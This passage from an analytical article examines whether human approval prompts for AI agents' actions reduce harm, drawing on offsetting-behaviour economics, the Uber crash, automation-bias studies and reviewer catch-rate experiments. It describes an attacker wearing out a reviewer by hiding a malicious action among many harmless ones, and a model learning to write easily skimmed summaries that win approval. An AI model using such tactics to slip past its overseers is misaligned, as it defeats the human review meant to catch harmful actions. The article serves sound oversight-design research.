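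Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the percentages don't describe any real team. Still, a designer who doubles v and leaves c unchanged is probably too optimistic. Even Turan's exhausted reviewer catches more than Anthropic's testers did on average.

### Total harm and net benefit

A gate that increases total damage can still be better than no gate, because wider use also brings more benefit. In the example, a harmless command brings $10 of benefit and a harmful one does $500 of damage. If the gate raises use by half and k by 20%, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful commands, the agent proposes 1,500 commands, of which 18 are harmful and about 15.6 of those get through. Damage rises from $5,000 to about $7,800, but the 1,482 harmless commands are worth $14,820, so the net benefit rises from $4,900 to about $7,000.

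If each harmful command cost $950 instead, the unreviewed agent would be worth $400 a month, while the gated operation, which runs 50% more commands, would be worth only about $50.

Economic models separate harm and benefit in the same way. In a numerical exercise in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), a small expansion of AI in one sector raised human welfare in 25 of 27 parameter settings, but it reduced total diversion by misaligned AI in only 14 of those 25. In the other 11, the economic gain outweighed the added risk.

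Economists call a loss of care in response to a safety rule *offsetting behaviour*. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (Hause, 2006) derives exact conditions under which this behaviour outweighs the rule's direct effect. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Food Safety Policies* (Nganje, Miljkovic and colleagues, 2007) applies Hause's model to food poisoning. In this model, expected loss is the probability of an accident, which people can lower by taking care, multiplied by the size of the loss, which the rule lowers. The offset is "partial" if the rule still reduces expected loss and "dominant" if the rule increases it. For a gate, a dominant offset means that (1 + k)(1 − c) is more than 1.

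People in this model choose the level of care that minimises their expected loss plus the cost of the care. Suppose every extra dollar of care cuts the probability of an accident by the same percentage. Then, as long as they still find some care worth paying for, they respond to a safety rule by reducing care until their expected loss is exactly what it was before. They are still better off because they spend less on care. Even when the offset is dominant, they save more on care than their expected loss rises.

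That reassuring result depends on the same person taking the care and suffering the loss. At an approval gate, the programmer saves the effort of writing a careful instruction, but the company or its customers may suffer the loss if data is deleted. The harm can then exceed the savings, so a designer should calculate the net benefit for each group as well as for everyone together.

A model of competition between AI developers gives some reason to doubt that total harm will often rise. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the model with Robert Trager, explains that companies may respond to a safety breakthrough by building riskier and more capable systems, and that competition can cancel the entire safety gain. Total risk rises only under quite restrictive assumptions. But those companies start with a real improvement in safety. A degraded gate provides little or no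 improvement, so a much smaller increase in risk-taking is enough to leave people worse off.

### When the gate displaced something better

So far the comparison has been with an unreviewed agent. If the gate took the place of another control, the fair baseline is that control. Let c₀ be the share of harmful actions the old control caught. Harm relative to keeping it, with the same volume and severity, is

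(1 + k)(1 − c)/(1 − c₀).

Even if nobody becomes less careful in what they propose, the gate increases harm whenever c is below c₀. Suppose a team used to catch 40% of harmful changes by reviewing finished code before release, then dropped that review because a person was now approving every command. If that person catches 13.6%, harm rises by 44%.

Anthropic's experiment is a more extreme case. The testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the classifier let 116 through. A company that replaced the classifier with reviewers like these would let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands.

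Keeping both controls avoids the displacement, but the second one may add little. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Putting the testers behind the classifier would therefore have cut the misses from 116 to 110. That is a catch rate of about 5% for the added gate, compared with the 13.6% that the testers achieved on their own. If the added human check led people to propose more than about 5% more harmful actions, the pair would do worse than the classifier alone. Six commands are too few for a precise estimate, but anyone adding a gate to an existing control should measure what share of that control's misses the gate catches.

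### What the averages leave out

The break-even formula gives every harmful action equal weight. Suppose nine of the 10 harmful commands each cost $100 and the tenth costs $1 million. A reviewer who catches only the nine small ones has a 90% catch rate but prevents less than 0.1% of the damage. Where losses vary this much, c and k should both measure damage instead of the number of actions. That makes them hard to estimate, because they then depend mostly on events that have rarely or never happened.

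The formula also treats harms as independent, but they often aren't. An agent that has misunderstood which database is live may repeat the error in every command that follows, and a reviewer who accepts the first may accept them all. Two teams could have the same average catch rate even if one misses a few harmful commands every week and the other misses every harmful command on a single afternoon. The second team is in more danger if failures do more damage together than apart, as when an agent destroys a database and then its backups.

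An added safeguard can also introduce new failures. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that more guards at a nuclear site might produce less security. Each new guard is also a possible infiltrator, and in the simulation this was enough to make security fall after an initial rise. Similarly, an approval system gives an attacker a new account to steal. The calculation should add this harm as a separate term, because it can't be represented as a multiple of the old harm.

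Ghaffarzadegan also tested Sagan's "overcompensation", in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, though it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. This is some evidence that relaxation alone won't ruin a safeguard. However, the simulated administrators notice when security falls short and hire more guards, whereas a company whose reviewer approves by reflex may not notice the problem. A reply to Sagan, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, argues that such effects show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Likewise, a positive k is a reason to do the calculation for a gate, and c may well be large enough to outweigh it.

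Catastrophic losses need separate treatment even when the estimates are good. Suppose an unreviewed agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of making an error that would bankrupt the company, and a failed gate raises that chance by 20%. Over ten years, the chance of bankruptcy rises from about 11% to about 13%. A good average monthly result doesn't make up for this, because a bankrupt company can't earn the money back. For such actions, the designer should first decide what probability of ruin is acceptable, and block the action outright if neither the agent alone nor the agent with its reviewer can meet that limit.

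## Estimating how far people relax because a gate exists

The break-even calculation needs a value for k, the proportional rise in harmful proposals that the gate causes. An approval log can't provide one, because it records only what people proposed with the gate in place. Most of the evidence on this kind of relaxation comes from other safety measures, especially those in cars, where economists have argued for fifty years about how much of the benefit is lost because people drive less carefully.

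### Moral hazard and risk compensation

*Moral hazard* means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the cost or the blame. For example, a team with a deadline might release an agent after half the usual testing because a reviewer will check its actions and share the blame for any mistakes they approve.

*Risk compensation* means behaving less carefully because one feels better protected. A programmer who would never let an unattended agent edit personal files outside the project might allow it once each change requires approval. The programmer still bears the loss if the agent deletes the files.

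The two need different remedies when the reviewer has stopped catching anything. The programmer overestimates how much protection the prompt gives, and would probably withdraw the permission after learning the true catch rate. The team may know that the reviewer approves everything and still test less because the reviewer will share the blame. Telling the team the catch rate would therefore change little, but holding it responsible for every harmful proposal, approved or not, might change more.

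Less testing raises k. Wider permissions may show up instead as more damage per harmful action, which the earlier formula counts separately as s.

### What drivers did with safer cars

US regulations of 1966 required car makers to fit seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them, but in 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that the rules had saved no lives. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he explains that the rules caused more accidents but that these tended to be less harmful, so about as many drivers died as before.

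Robertson (1977), an early critic, describes Peltzman's conclusion in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* as being that more deaths outside cars offset the benefit to the people inside. A gate could shift harm to other people in a similar way if a programmer who feels protected by the prompt takes risks with customers' data.

Robertson objected that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among people in crashes. Later studies also found much less compensation than Peltzman had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation in data covering many years, but the devices' direct benefit appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Peltzman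 now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says critics accept that people respond to safety rules but disagree about how much.

US states passed seat-belt laws at different times in the 1980s and 1990s, which allowed a better test. Researchers could compare states that had just passed a law with those that hadn't yet. Cohen and Einav (2003) did this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* and found that the laws cut deaths among people in cars by 4 to 6%. Belts saved significantly fewer lives than the US road safety agency had estimated, but the study found no significant support for the theory that belted drivers take more risks. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, by Anderson, Liang and Sabia, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data and found a reduction of 5 to 9% for laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing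 a belt.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think that most research on car safety still misses compensation. Studies based on crash tests or police crash reports find that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, but studies of statewide death rates find about 10%. A crash test has no driver who could respond to wearing a belt. Police reports cover only people who crashed, so they can't show whether belts led to more crashes, whereas state death rates reflect everyone who drove.

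Compensation can explain only part of that gap. Careful drivers are more likely to wear belts, which makes belts look more effective in crash reports than they are. Maheshri and Winston also acknowledge that the studies don't all estimate the same quantity. They add that belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023 while road deaths fell by only about 2%. They find it hard to identify another change that could have hidden the benefit, though smartphones seem an obvious candidate.

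The response also seems to vary with the device and the driver. In earlier work with Fred Mannering, Maheshri and Winston found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes, but they also cite evidence that newer driver-assistance technology reduces accidents and deaths. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* looks at Formula One racing, where drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. But racing drivers are paid to use added safety to go faster. A team hurrying to launch a product before a competitor may resemble a racing driver more than a commuter does.

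### Why partial compensation can be enough

On the whole, the critics have the stronger case about cars. Drivers usually compensate only in part, and some good studies can't detect any compensation. This is less reassuring for an approval gate because a degraded gate, unlike a seat belt, doesn't work well.

Suppose a seat belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, as one set of crash tests found, but drivers lose a fifth of that benefit by driving less carefully. Their risk is then 36% lower than without a belt, so the belt is still well worth wearing. A loss that large means the less careful driving raised their risk by about 16%. The same increase in risk would cancel the whole benefit of a gate whose reviewer caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did.

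People relax according to how much protection they think a gate gives them, so a weak gate that they believe is strong can make them relax as much as a strong one. Suppose a team believes that the reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions, and so expects the gate to cut harm to 20% of the old level. If the team relaxes and proposes 40% more harmful actions, it expects harm to be 28% of the old level, which loses only a tenth of the expected reduction. But if the reviewer really catches 13.6%, harm ends up 21% higher than with no gate.

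In general, if people believe the catch rate is b and give back a fraction f of the benefit they expect, then

k = f × b/(1 − b).

The actual catch rate, c, doesn't appear in this formula, so a gate that used to work is particularly dangerous. People may have decided how much care to take when the reviewer was catching most harmful actions. If the reviewer gradually stops reading, the approvals look the same, and nobody has a reason to become more careful again.

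### Sagan's three mechanisms

A company that doubts its reviewer may add a second one, much as officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan describes three ways adding guards could make a site less secure.

*Common-mode failure* is a single fault that disables all the supposedly separate protections. An extra aircraft engine helps if another engine stops, but it could also catch fire and bring down the plane. At a guarded site, the equivalent is a guard who works for the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. At an approval gate, two reviewers could rely on the same misleading summary from the agent.

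*Shirking* happens when each person does less because others are also checking. The design researcher Don Norman gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the reviewers missed the error partly because there were so many of them.

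The mechanism closest to k is *overcompensation*, the extra risk people take because they feel protected, such as doing more dangerous work at a site that seems secure. Norman adds that dedicated workers will get around any safeguard that stops them from finishing their work, for instance by propping open a locked door. A programmer can do much the same by saving a rule that lets commands run without an approval prompt.

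Sagan illustrates shirking with a model in which one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each guard's chance falls to zero. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Matthew Bunn replies that there are no public data on how strong these effects are, and that the fall to zero depends on subtracting a fixed amount. If each added guard instead reduces every guard's current chance by 15%, it never reaches zero. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops the attack, treating the guards' chances as independent.

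| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn also thinks that more guards could make each one more effective, because guards are more likely to fight than run away if they expect to win. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, so that one traitor can't act alone. But Bunn notes that hurried hiring can mean weaker background checks and less training. Bunn suggests gathering data from exercises with mock attackers, though guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

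The simulation by Ghaffarzadegan described earlier supported two of the three mechanisms, common-mode failure and shirking. Shirking didn't reduce security by itself, but it wasted guards and increased the harm from infiltrators. The third mechanism, overcompensation, instead reduced that harm, because the simulated managers cut back on risky work when they saw that security had fallen.

But over a longer simulated period, Ghaffarzadegan found that overcompensation used up the site's safety margin. The managers kept adding risky facilities whenever security seemed adequate, until the site could no longer withstand infiltrators. Weaker attackers only delayed this. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it suggests how a gate could become dangerous without any sudden change in behaviour. A company might keep widening an agent's permissions as long as nothing goes wrong, and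 have no margin left when its reviewer becomes less attentive.

### The Uber test-vehicle crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

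| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It kept changing the classification, each time ignoring where she had been before, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent and held back hard braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
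| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If the danger remained afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the force of the impact. The NTSB wrote that the "primary countermeasure in an emergency situation was the vehicle operator".

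The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

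The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was active when a person drove but not when Uber's system did. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked ideally and the driver did nothing. The braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. An equally distracted person driving an ordinary Volvo would therefore probably have done less harm.

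The NTSB's evidence only partly supports the view that Uber removed the brakes because a person was watching. Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for disabling the Volvo system: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands. The one-second delay is better evidence of relaxation because its design relied explicitly on the operator. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies, kept Volvo's braking on and dropped the delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

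Uber also relaxed its supervision. Each car carried two employees until autumn 2017, when Uber cut that to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors said that they rarely watched the recordings. One crash isn't enough to estimate k, but it does show that a company can weaken several other protections while still counting on the person who is supposed to step in.

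### Yan's three permission designs

An experiment with AI agents gives some more direct evidence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and payments. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

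One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven overreach actions, to the person. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% in the other group. For reading private messages, the figures were 74% and 35%.

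This might be relaxation. People who have just written rules for the assistant may feel that they have already made the important decisions, and look less closely at each prompt. But there are other explanations, because the approval rates aren't directly comparable. The rule-writers saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. Someone strongly opposed to the assistant reading private messages could choose "never", and would then get no prompt to refuse, so their objection wouldn't lower the approval rate.

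That can't explain the whole difference, because the 20-point gap in blocking covers all the overreach, including what the rules blocked automatically. Yan also assigned some later participants to the rule-writing group without randomising. Excluding them widens the gap to 25 points but leaves only 16 rule-writers. So the design probably did weaken protection, but the experiment can't show why, because the groups differed in when they made decisions, how broad those decisions were and how many prompts they saw.

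Two other results are evidence against the simple explanation that people relax because they feel safe. The rule-writers didn't report feeling reliably more in control than the other groups. People whose assistant had an AI model screening its actions approved 46.1% of the overreach, only slightly more than those with no screening. If any extra layer of protection made people careless, this group should have relaxed too.

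Yan's study also can't give a value for k. The assistant's actions were scripted, so the existence of a check couldn't lead anyone to propose something more harmful. Protection was weaker mostly because of what people approved, which affects the catch rate rather than k. The participants also had no money or data at stake. Maheshri and Winston raise a similar objection to research in controlled environments, where people have no real risk to respond to.

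### Measuring k

An organisation can measure k for its own gate by introducing the gate in stages. The method resembles the studies of seat-belt laws, except that the organisation can randomly choose which teams get the gate first.

1. Record every action that the agents propose, for all teams, starting some weeks before any team has the gate.
2. Turn the gate on for a random half of the teams, and let the others carry on without it for now.
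3. Have people who don't know which teams have the gate judge a sample of the proposals from both halves, and count the harmful ones.
4. Compare how the rate of harmful proposals changed in the two halves.

Suppose both halves start with 100 harmful proposals per 10,000. Three months later, the teams with the gate are at 144 and the others at 120. A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the gate for a 44% rise, but part of that rise happened everywhere, perhaps because a new model was more reckless or the work had become harder. The estimate is

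k = (144/100) / (120/100) − 1 = 0.2.

The count has to come from proposals before review, because the harm that gets through also depends on the catch rate. It also has to include actions that a saved rule lets run without a prompt. Otherwise, the organisation would have the same problem as researchers who see only the drivers who crashed. If an agent retries a rejected command five times, that should count as one harmful proposal, because only teams with a gate have rejections and counting each retry would inflate their total.

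The organisation should separately record how many actions each team runs and what permissions it grants, because k leaves these out. It should also record how much each team tests before release. The comparison should run long enough to show whether k grows as people get used to the gate, since teams may be more careful at first, especially if they know they are being measured.

The main difficulty is that harmful proposals are rare. A 13.6% catch rate can offset a rise of at most about 16%, and an 80% chance of detecting a rise that size requires roughly 700 harmful proposals in each half of the teams. At 10 a month in each half, that would take nearly six years. Adjusting for the earlier period, as in the example, roughly doubles the number needed, and differences between teams raise it further. A large company might manage this, but a small one would have to count something more common,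 such as commands that go beyond the task, or repeat its break-even calculation with a range of values for k.

The agent's own contribution to k is easier to measure. Developers can run the same agent on the same tasks in an isolated environment and tell it in half the runs that a person must approve each action. They can then compare the actions it proposes with and without that message, and repeat the test thousands of times without risking damage.

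Once the gate is running everywhere, the organisation can run one more random comparison for people. It tells a randomly chosen half of the teams what share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, and tells the other half nothing. If the informed teams start to propose fewer harmful actions, they had been relying on protection they didn't have. If they carry on as before, moral hazard becomes a more likely explanation, and the organisation could try holding teams responsible for what they propose even when a reviewer has approved it.

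## Estimating what the reviewer still catches

The other number in the break-even calculation is c, the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer rejects. It is easier to measure than k, because an experimenter can plant a harmful item and see whether the reviewer rejects it. In experiments with AI agents, reviewers have caught from about 5% to about 80% of the problems. A designer who uses one of these figures needs to know what made it high or low.

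### Why attention fades

Most of what a reviewer reads is harmless. If 10 commands in 1,000 are harmful and reading a command carefully takes 30 seconds, the reviewer reads for 50 minutes, on average, to reach each harmful one. Carefully reading the other 99 commands in that time has the same result as approving them by reflex, so the reviewer learns from experience that reading makes no difference.

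Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. One had checked closely at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The effect of a better agent is therefore hard to predict, because fewer mistakes lower H, the number of harmful proposals, but also give the reviewer less reason to check, which lowers c.

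The volume of agent output makes this worse. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them, and the reviewer is usually trying to do their own work at the same time.

Even a reviewer who reads the prompt can be unable to tell what the action will do. The prompt for `npm test` shows only those two words, but the command runs whatever script the project's configuration file assigns to that name. If the agent has just edited that file, `npm test` could delete a directory, and the prompt would look the same as before.

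Showing the reviewer more doesn't necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise a web agent through an interface that lists its plan and each of its steps. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, the person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. One participant ordered a pizza with side dishes and believed the log, which recorded three items going into the cart, but the cart held only two.

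The researchers then built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but they were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. A study this small could easily fail to detect a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that a gate is safer just because reviewers like the new prompt and get through it quickly.

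*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how prompts might get worse over time. Developers often train models on human feedback. If they count a tired reviewer's approvals as signs of good work, the model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval. The paper presents this as a risk but doesn't measure it.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Automation complacency* means checking a usually reliable automated system too little to notice when it fails. *Automation bias* means giving the system's output more weight than other evidence, even when that evidence is visible. A complacent programmer approves a command after reading only its description, "Run the test suite". A biased programmer reads the command, sees that it deletes a directory, and approves it anyway because they trust the description. A prompt that made people slow down might help the first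 programmer but would do little for the second, who has already read the command.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both effects with 80 students, though the report calls both automation bias. The students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever the plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

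There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 3.92 wrong instructions followed | No instructions to follow |
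| All 100 events | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, which people without it almost never missed. They also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They still did better overall because the aid helped them with the other 88 events.

On average, the students thought that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overconfidence in it doesn't explain the misses. They knew that it was fallible and still didn't watch the gauges closely enough. The students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

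Skitka doesn't calculate how unreliable the aid would have to be before people were better off without it, but the published averages allow a rough estimate. Where the aid worked, it added 11.18 correct responses over 88 events, or 0.127 per event. Where it failed to announce an event, it cost 2.26 responses over six events, or 0.377 per event. If it fails to announce a fraction p of events, the gain and the loss cancel when

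0.377p = 0.127(1 − p),

which gives p ≈ 0.25. The aid stops paying when it misses about a quarter of events.

This estimate leaves out the six events for which the aid gave wrong instructions. It also mixes two ways of scoring, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, but counted only the right response as correct for the other 88. The published totals imply that people without the aid got those six events right. If they did, and half of the aid's failures were wrong instructions, as in the experiment, the break-even point would drop to about 20%. Both figures assume that people wouldn't watch more closely as the aid got worse, though they probably would, at least once they noticed.

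The nearest equivalent at an approval gate is a warning label that software puts on risky commands. Reviewers will probably catch more of the dangerous commands that have a label and fewer of those that don't. Whether the label helps overall depends on how many dangerous commands the software fails to label.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested some obvious remedies. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. The second crew member also had arithmetic problems to do, much as a second approver usually has other work. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no significant difference either, and neither did training people that they must check. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.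 So a company that adds another approver, or a line asking people to check carefully, may gain very little.

### Anthropic's swapped command

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, reviewers worked at an actual approval prompt. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

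The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, the rate used in the break-even calculation. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated classifier's rate stayed at 89% regardless of session length.

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger source of doubt. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no files or customers of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at work. But they also knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which may have made them more careful. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

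Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could raise its catch rate by choosing its reviewers well. The fall from 17% early on to 5% later also comes from comparing different testers. People who approve quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the start.

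Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result in the article announcing that the product would become the default. The figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the classifier blocks harmless work. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, found it entirely believable that people tire of confirming actions, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the article's claim that auto mode resists instructions an attacker has planted in a file or web page.

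Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

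A catch rate of 13.6% is therefore a reasonable starting guess for someone who approves commands all day, but not for every kind of approval. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but rejecting it for either reason requires reading at least some of it. Plans come up much less often than permission prompts and describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do.

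### When reviewing more catches less

If people get worse with each prompt, sending them fewer prompts might catch more. Turan explores this with the simulated reviewer mentioned earlier. After ℓ requests, the probability that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is

Reviewing everything was worse than reviewing a well-chosen share at every capacity Turan tried. With a capacity of 50, reviewing everything let through 39% of the dangerous actions, compared with 22% when the reviewer saw 72% of all actions. With a capacity of 10, reviewing everything let through 69%, compared with 56% when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions.

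The result depends on how well the software picks out dangerous actions. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are harmful, and a reviewer catches every harmful action among the first 25 requests but only 20% of the harmful actions after that.

| What the reviewer sees | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, in random order | 10 | 4 |
| 25 chosen by good software | 8 | 8 |
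| 25 chosen at random | 2.5 on average | 2.5 |

Extra requests do damage by pushing the dangerous ones further back in the queue, so the reviewer is tired by the time they reach them. If the software can't tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, sending fewer actions to the reviewer only means that more dangerous ones run unreviewed.

Turan's fatigue curve is assumed, not measured, and it looks optimistic next to Anthropic's testers, who caught only about 17% even when fresh. If the reviewer in the table caught 17% of harmful actions in the first 25 requests and 5% afterwards, good software would raise the number caught from about 0.8 to about 1.4 of the 10. More than eight harmful actions would still run. Cutting the number of prompts can't help much when the reviewer catches so little to begin with.

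An attacker could also wear the reviewer out on purpose. Turan simulated an attacker hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the malicious one to get through 40% of the time. When the software sent 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer missed anything.

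### People who look and still miss

Reviewers also miss things for reasons other than fatigue and inattention. After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a test the participant could see in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it passed the tests but broke a requirement. In a billing task, for instance, it ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

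Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required tests, but many just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. They produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases, for example by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. In five of those, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't recognise what it meant.

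Participants needed to know what to test, and they could not have learned this by paying closer attention. Their catch rates varied accordingly. They fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A designer should therefore estimate c separately for each kind of harm that matters, because a single value can hide one that the reviewer almost never catches.

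The experiment also offers weak evidence that attention fades quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and participants who had already seen a visible failure did no better overall than those who hadn't. But if the effect is real, a reviewer who has just caught a serious error may be careless again within a task or two.

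Participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half of the experiment, compared with 28% in the first. Between the halves, they saw the results of their first three tasks. Practice may also explain some of the improvement. In the second half, participants targeted their checks better and were better at interpreting the results of those checks, but they didn't check more often.

### Where review helps

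Human review looks more useful in a study of *dark patterns*, designs that steer people into something they may not want, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave 22 people 16 shopping, social media and video tasks on web pages that each contained one dark pattern. Participants did eight of the tasks themselves. For the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator, a web agent from OpenAI, and could abandon the task or let the agent continue.

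People overseeing the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (The paper's text gives 14 improvements, which doesn't match its figures.) Much of the improvement was due to the agent, though. In an earlier test without a human overseer, the agent, Operator, avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user what to do in the other five.

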